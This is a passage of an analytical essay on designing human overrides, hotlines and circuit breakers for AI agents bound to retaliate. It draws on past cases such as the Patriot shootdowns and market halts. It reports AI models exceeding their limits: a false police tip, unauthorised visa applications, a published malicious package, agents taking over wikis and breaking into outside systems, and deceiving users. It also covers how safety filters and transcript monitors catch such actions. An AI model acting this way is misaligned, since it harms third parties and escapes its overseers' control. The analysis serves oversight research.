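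Some of the signals that day may also have been fake. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. US authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash, though researchers dispute how much they mattered.

In a smaller case, two programs drove prices out of control even though neither misread anything. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen described two Amazon booksellers who were each asking over a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics text. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first. Together these rules raised both prices by about 27% a day. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million in 52 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers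 stepped in.

Each pricing rule was harmless on its own. If the first seller had undercut the second by 25%, prices would have fallen, because 0.75 × 1.27 is less than 1. Whether retaliation escalates also depends on multiplying the two sides' responses, so a government can't tell whether its agent is safe without knowing how its neighbour's agent responds. The booksellers' mistake cost them no money, because their prices were only offers, which they could change before anybody paid.

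### Missiles fired at friendly aircraft

American Patriot air-defence batteries killed three allied aircrew during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first two were aboard a British aircraft, and Hammond and colleagues cite that shootdown as a case of operators trusting a machine. The battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The British military inquiry also blamed the classification criteria, which were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world. Criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much narrower.

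Shortly afterwards, another Patriot's radar mistakenly locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer responding to a false missile track ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. People were present throughout, but the officer did not realise that the order would remove the last barrier to firing.

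The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions over an area with some 60 Patriot units. The batteries could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could kill people. Two aircraft shot down in two million observations would be an error rate of one in a million. Of all these cases, the Patriot shootings are the closest to a false trigger for an irrevocable threat, because they combined a mistaken classification with an irreversible act.

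### A tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed that it "may have information regarding this case" and had seen someone matching the description near the scene. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

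Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found it in the tip website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. The harm was small because the tip could not lead to any action until a person read it. A website that automatically sent officers to a suspect's address would have acted on the tip months before Anthropic noticed.

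Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the cases it covers, including the tip, had minimal real-world impact. Slow procedures provided similar protection elsewhere. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic contacted it in October.

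Mythos 5's malicious package met no such delay. It was online for only about an hour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), but one of the 15 systems that ran it was set up to install packages automatically. Removing the package could not undo what it had already done there. The model that submitted the false tip had done nothing technically difficult, while Mythos 5 had worked for hours to publish its package, but the harm each did depended largely on whether the receiving system waited for a person before acting.

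OpenAI was also slow to notice its agents' mistakes. In October the company disclosed two incidents that it rated critical, months after they had happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A month earlier, after a news report about a wiki site its agents had taken over, it acknowledged that they had taken over wiki sites to use as message boards (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). The White House now requires AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately, but companies can only do this for incidents they have noticed.

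### Agents that tried to stop

The flash crash and the Patriot shootings happened too quickly for people to think. The runs in which Claude models attacked real systems lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching closely enough to do so. An override channel therefore depends on someone monitoring the system closely enough to notice when to use it.

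In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped by itself. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and had wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It realised its mistake in the middle of an attack on other organisations' accounts and stopped immediately. An irrevocably committed agent that realised the same thing would have had to carry on. Even for this model, stopping was partly luck, because it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

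An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, so it is unclear how much the inability to abort contributed. But giving an agent a way to report that its task has gone wrong takes little effort, and an irrevocable commitment deliberately removes the option of acting on such a report.

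### Testing a trigger that should almost never go off

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Many of the flags were probably correct, since even a harmless transcript can contain a web address. But an agent bound to act on every flag would have acted about 1.3 million times for each run involved in an incident.

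The search worked because a flag led only to a second look. Learned detectors are well suited to flagging material for review, which leaves time to correct their mistakes, but they can also miss things. Anthropic's original search had overlooked a whole set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.

There are too few real cases to estimate accurately how often a detector would catch the next one. One of Anthropic's filters, which blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent, would have stopped two of the three main incidents, but the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 9% to 99%. Another filter would have stopped all three, but its true rate could still be as low as 29% at the same confidence level.

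Simulated cases provide larger samples but are less realistic. In a simulated exercise like the ones that went wrong, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In a replica of Mythos 5's incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the results don't show what they would do in a real system. The problem is worse for a retaliation trigger, because its designers can't stage a real attack to see whether the agent responds differently.

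Explaining a mistake afterwards also takes time. In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Agents can also be deceptive, as they were in 25 of the 44 cases listed in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic needed about six weeks to revise its explanation, even with full access to its own models and logs. A government whose city had just lost power would have to decide much sooner, and with far less evidence, whether its neighbour's agent had made a mistake.

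## The record of hotlines, circuit breakers and override channels

A government whose agent has blacked out a foreign city by mistake has to convince the other government that it was an error, keep both sides from striking again for a while, and stop its own agent. Hotlines, stock market circuit breakers and human overrides serve roughly these purposes in other settings. Nobody has tried them on an irrevocably committed AI agent, which by definition has no override, but their record helps show what a government gives up by going without an override.

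### The line between Moscow and Washington

Schelling, known for his work on binding threats, was also among the first to propose a hotline. He and Jess Gorkin, editor of the magazine *Parade*, suggested one to American officials in 1958, according to Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how badly the two leaders needed fast communication. That December the United States submitted a working paper on war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication, according to Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963. They chose a teletype because a telephone call could increase the danger through hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation.

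According to The Liberty Incident, a researcher's website, the hotline carried only New Year greetings until 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, then sent President Lyndon Johnson a message that took 12 minutes to reach the Pentagon. The terminal was at the Pentagon, so the defense secretary had the line extended to the White House. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June.

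The hotline worked best on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were heading for the ship only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

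Two days later Kosygin used the same line to deliver an ultimatum. If Israel didn't stop fighting, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take all necessary actions, "including military". The leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, the Americans made no counter-threat, and the fighting ended. Simon and Simon mainly credit the Americans' level-headed reaction. They also note that the ultimatum did not irrevocably commit the Soviet Union, since Kosygin ended by asking for Johnson's views. If a bound agent had been in charge of the Soviet threat, Johnson's replies could have helped only by getting Israel to stop in time.

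Governments can be slow to communicate even over a fast line. On 6 June about ten hours passed between the Soviet leadership's decision on a message and its transmission, and Johnson took another five hours to reply. Leaders using a fast line may also act before slower sources report. On 10 June a KGB officer was supposed to find out over lunch how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but the lunch took place too late to be of use.

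### Calls that went unanswered

The United States and China have had much less success. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. When the Americans called, "it just rang", a former Pentagon adviser recalled in an Associated Press story carried by the Nepali news site Setopati. Officers from the two sides spoke roughly 24 hours later. In 2021 the two militaries disagreed over whether the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, had asked to meet the right Chinese official. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes this failed attempt to renew contact and many others.

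In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. US defence secretary Lloyd Austin called his Chinese counterpart within hours, but the minister declined to talk, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China's defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. *A Crisis in Communication*, a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, attributes the refusal to a basic difference in how the two governments understand crisis communication.

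David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement, said Chinese officers answered American test calls, so the equipment wasn't the problem. Regular tests can show that a line works, but not that anyone will answer it in a crisis.

A government may also fail to use a hotline. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two militaries had a hotline, yet India publicly explained the accident only two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. Pakistan did not retaliate. An agent committed to retaliating for any missile that crossed the border would have done so well before India explained. The language models in Payne's simulated crises did worse than India, because they never disclosed an accident.

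### What would make "it was an accident" believable

An aggressor can also claim to have made a mistake, so an apology alone is not evidence of one. If the neighbour thinks there is a 20% chance that the blackout was an error, an apology alone should not change that estimate.

A message is more convincing if it refers to something the other side can check for itself. In 1967 Soviet media claimed that American aircraft were fighting for Israel. Johnson replied on the hotline that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. The Soviet government checked with its ships' crews in the Mediterranean, who confirmed that American planes had not taken part, and the claim disappeared from the Soviet press. After a mistaken blackout, a government could likewise point to malformed traffic that the neighbour's own equipment would have recorded.

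The government can also do something that would hinder an attacker. Suppose it disconnects its agent for two days and lets the neighbour verify this. If 90% of innocent governments would do so but only 10% of attackers would, the neighbour should raise its estimate that the government is innocent from 20% to about 69%. Offering to repair the damage would help for the same reason, and so would calling before the neighbour has worked out who caused the blackout.

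Irrevocability makes such proof much harder to give. A government that can't disconnect its agent can only report that the agent has malfunctioned and might do so again, which would give the neighbour a reason to attack the agent. If the neighbour's agent is also bound, even a message that everyone believes can't prevent retaliation unless the designers programmed the agent to hold back when it receives one, in which case an attacker would send the same message to avoid retaliation.

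### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue on AI by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

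The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the channel as one the governments had agreed to establish.

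EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the alert channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared answers, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Staffing may matter most, because AI companies often learn of an incident first and a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. Companies can also learn late, as when Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

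### Halting the market

Stock exchanges can pause all traders at once. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. They were not triggered in the flash crash of May 2010, because the Dow Jones index fell by just less than the first threshold of 10%. A separate pause in futures trading that day lasted five seconds, which is too short for most people to understand what is happening but was long enough to interrupt programs that were reacting to each other.

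Regulators then made the halts more sensitive. From June 2010 a large company's shares stopped trading for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 price bands replaced this rule. They block trades too far from the recent average price, and pause trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also changed the market-wide thresholds to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the broader S&P 500 index. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes and the third closes the market for the day.

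Halting trading in individual shares can disrupt trading in related ones. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 such halts, many in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of its holdings had stopped trading. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and a working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that it had worked as intended. That is useful evidence, but the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody could observe how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts.

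Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied the trading pauses for individual shares introduced after the flash crash. Pauses tended to break price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

Traders may rush to sell before a halt traps them, which economists call the magnet effect. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), in *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, found that traders hurried their trades as the market approached a halt in October 1997. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and so more likely to reach the threshold. In January 2016, China introduced rules that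 paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to hurry. On 7 January, the market reopened after the first pause and hit the second threshold within minutes. Regulators suspended the rules that day, in their first week.

A compulsory pause after any strike would give governments time to talk before their agents retaliated, but it would favour whoever struck first, because the victim would have to wait. A financial exchange can impose a pause because it runs the system on which everyone trades. Two rival states have no common operator, so each would have to build the pause into its own agent and show the other that it had done so.

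### People who are supposed to stop the machine

An override helps only if somebody recognises the error and acts in time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students do simulated flying tasks, some of whom had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate.

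Experience doesn't reliably prevent people from acting on a false automated warning. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, a computer falsely warned professional pilots of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down although the other indicators looked normal, and many later remembered supporting evidence that had not been there.

The discerning officer in the earlier override example cancelled 95% of false executions. An officer who went along with the machine 65% of the time would cancel only 35%, so false executions would happen in 0.65% of years instead of 0.05%. Most people would presumably check more carefully before blacking out a city than before pressing a key in an experiment, but they would also be more frightened and might have less time.

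People who have watched a machine work well for months may stop paying attention to it. In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while the operator was looking at a phone. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay used up most of that time. A delay meant to prevent false alarms from triggering action can be fatal when the alarm is real and the operator doesn't take over.

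People can also make things worse when they intervene. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, flooded the market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight had no established way to switch everything off.

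Petrov and the American officers of 1979 and 1980 show that people can reject a machine's false alarm when they can check it against something else. No one knows how often people succeed at this, because investigators write long reports about disasters but rarely write about errors that an operator corrected.

### Promises to keep AI agents stoppable

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft would require models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

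A model that followed this code could not be an irrevocably committed agent. But it could still start a process that nobody could stop, such as a self-executing contract, and then comply with a shutdown command. A rule against unstoppable threats would therefore have to cover everything the model can start.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The compact is so far a proposal with no signatories.

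Trump and Xi have gone further on military uses, at least verbally. After they met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under that wording, a general who switched on an automatic retaliation system in January would arguably have been involved in a strike it launched in June. Only a rule requiring that someone be able to stop the strike after the trigger registers would exclude irrevocable commitments.

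### Choices in designing an override

The table lists the main choices for a government that wants its agent's threat to stay believable.

| Choice | Effect on credibility | Effect on false executions |
|---|---|---|
| Let more people cancel on their own authority | Lower, because the target needs to persuade only one | Fewer |
| Require several people to agree to cancel | Higher | More than if any one of them could cancel |
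| Cancel unless a separate sensor confirms the attack | Lower if an attacker could blind that sensor | Far fewer if the sensors fail independently |
| Cancel only on proof of an error | Higher | More, because proof may come too late |
| Allow more time before execution | Little change if the means of retaliation would survive, otherwise lower | Fewer, if someone uses the time |
| Tell the other side about the override | Lower if the target can plead or fake an error | Fewer, because an innocent target can send evidence |

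Several officers can do better than one. Suppose each officer, judging independently, would cancel 80% of false executions and 20% of genuine ones. The next table uses the earlier override inequality, in which the threat's strength must be at least 50 to deter the neighbour, and the same false-trigger rate of 1% a year.

| Who can cancel | Genuine executions cancelled | Strength of threat | False executions per year |
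|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20% | 72 | 0.20% |
| Any one of three | 49% | 46 | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 81 | 0.10% |
| All three together | 1% | 89 | 0.49% |

Compared with relying on one officer, requiring two of three to agree makes the threat stronger and halves the number of times it is carried out by mistake. The advantage shrinks if all three look at the same screen, so at least one should get information from elsewhere.

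The time allowed should depend on what has to happen in it. By the defense secretary's account, American officers needed almost six minutes to rule out an attack in 1979, while the Patriot operators in 2003 had only one minute. A ten-minute window might therefore be enough to compare sensors, but it would have been too short for Kosygin's first message to reach the Pentagon, or for the American and Chinese officers who took a day to speak in 2009. If the government wants to hear the neighbour's explanation before its agent acts, it probably needs a window of at least a day. A grid-defence agent could wait that long if its means of retaliation would survive the delay.

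Telling the neighbour about the override can also make an accident look deliberate. If the agent blacks out a city by mistake, the neighbour will know that somebody could have prevented it. The government could reduce this suspicion by keeping sealed records of what the officers saw and when, and handing them over afterwards.

An override also gives an enemy something else to capture or imitate. A neighbour that could forge a cancellation could attack without fear of punishment, and a third country that could forge a hotline message might persuade a government to call off a justified response or ignore a genuine apology. Requiring two officers at separate sites makes forgery harder but also makes a real cancellation easier to block. The government can limit the damage by letting the override stop the agent but never start it. Anyone who seized the override could then disarm the government,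 which is dangerous, but could not use its agent to black out a city.
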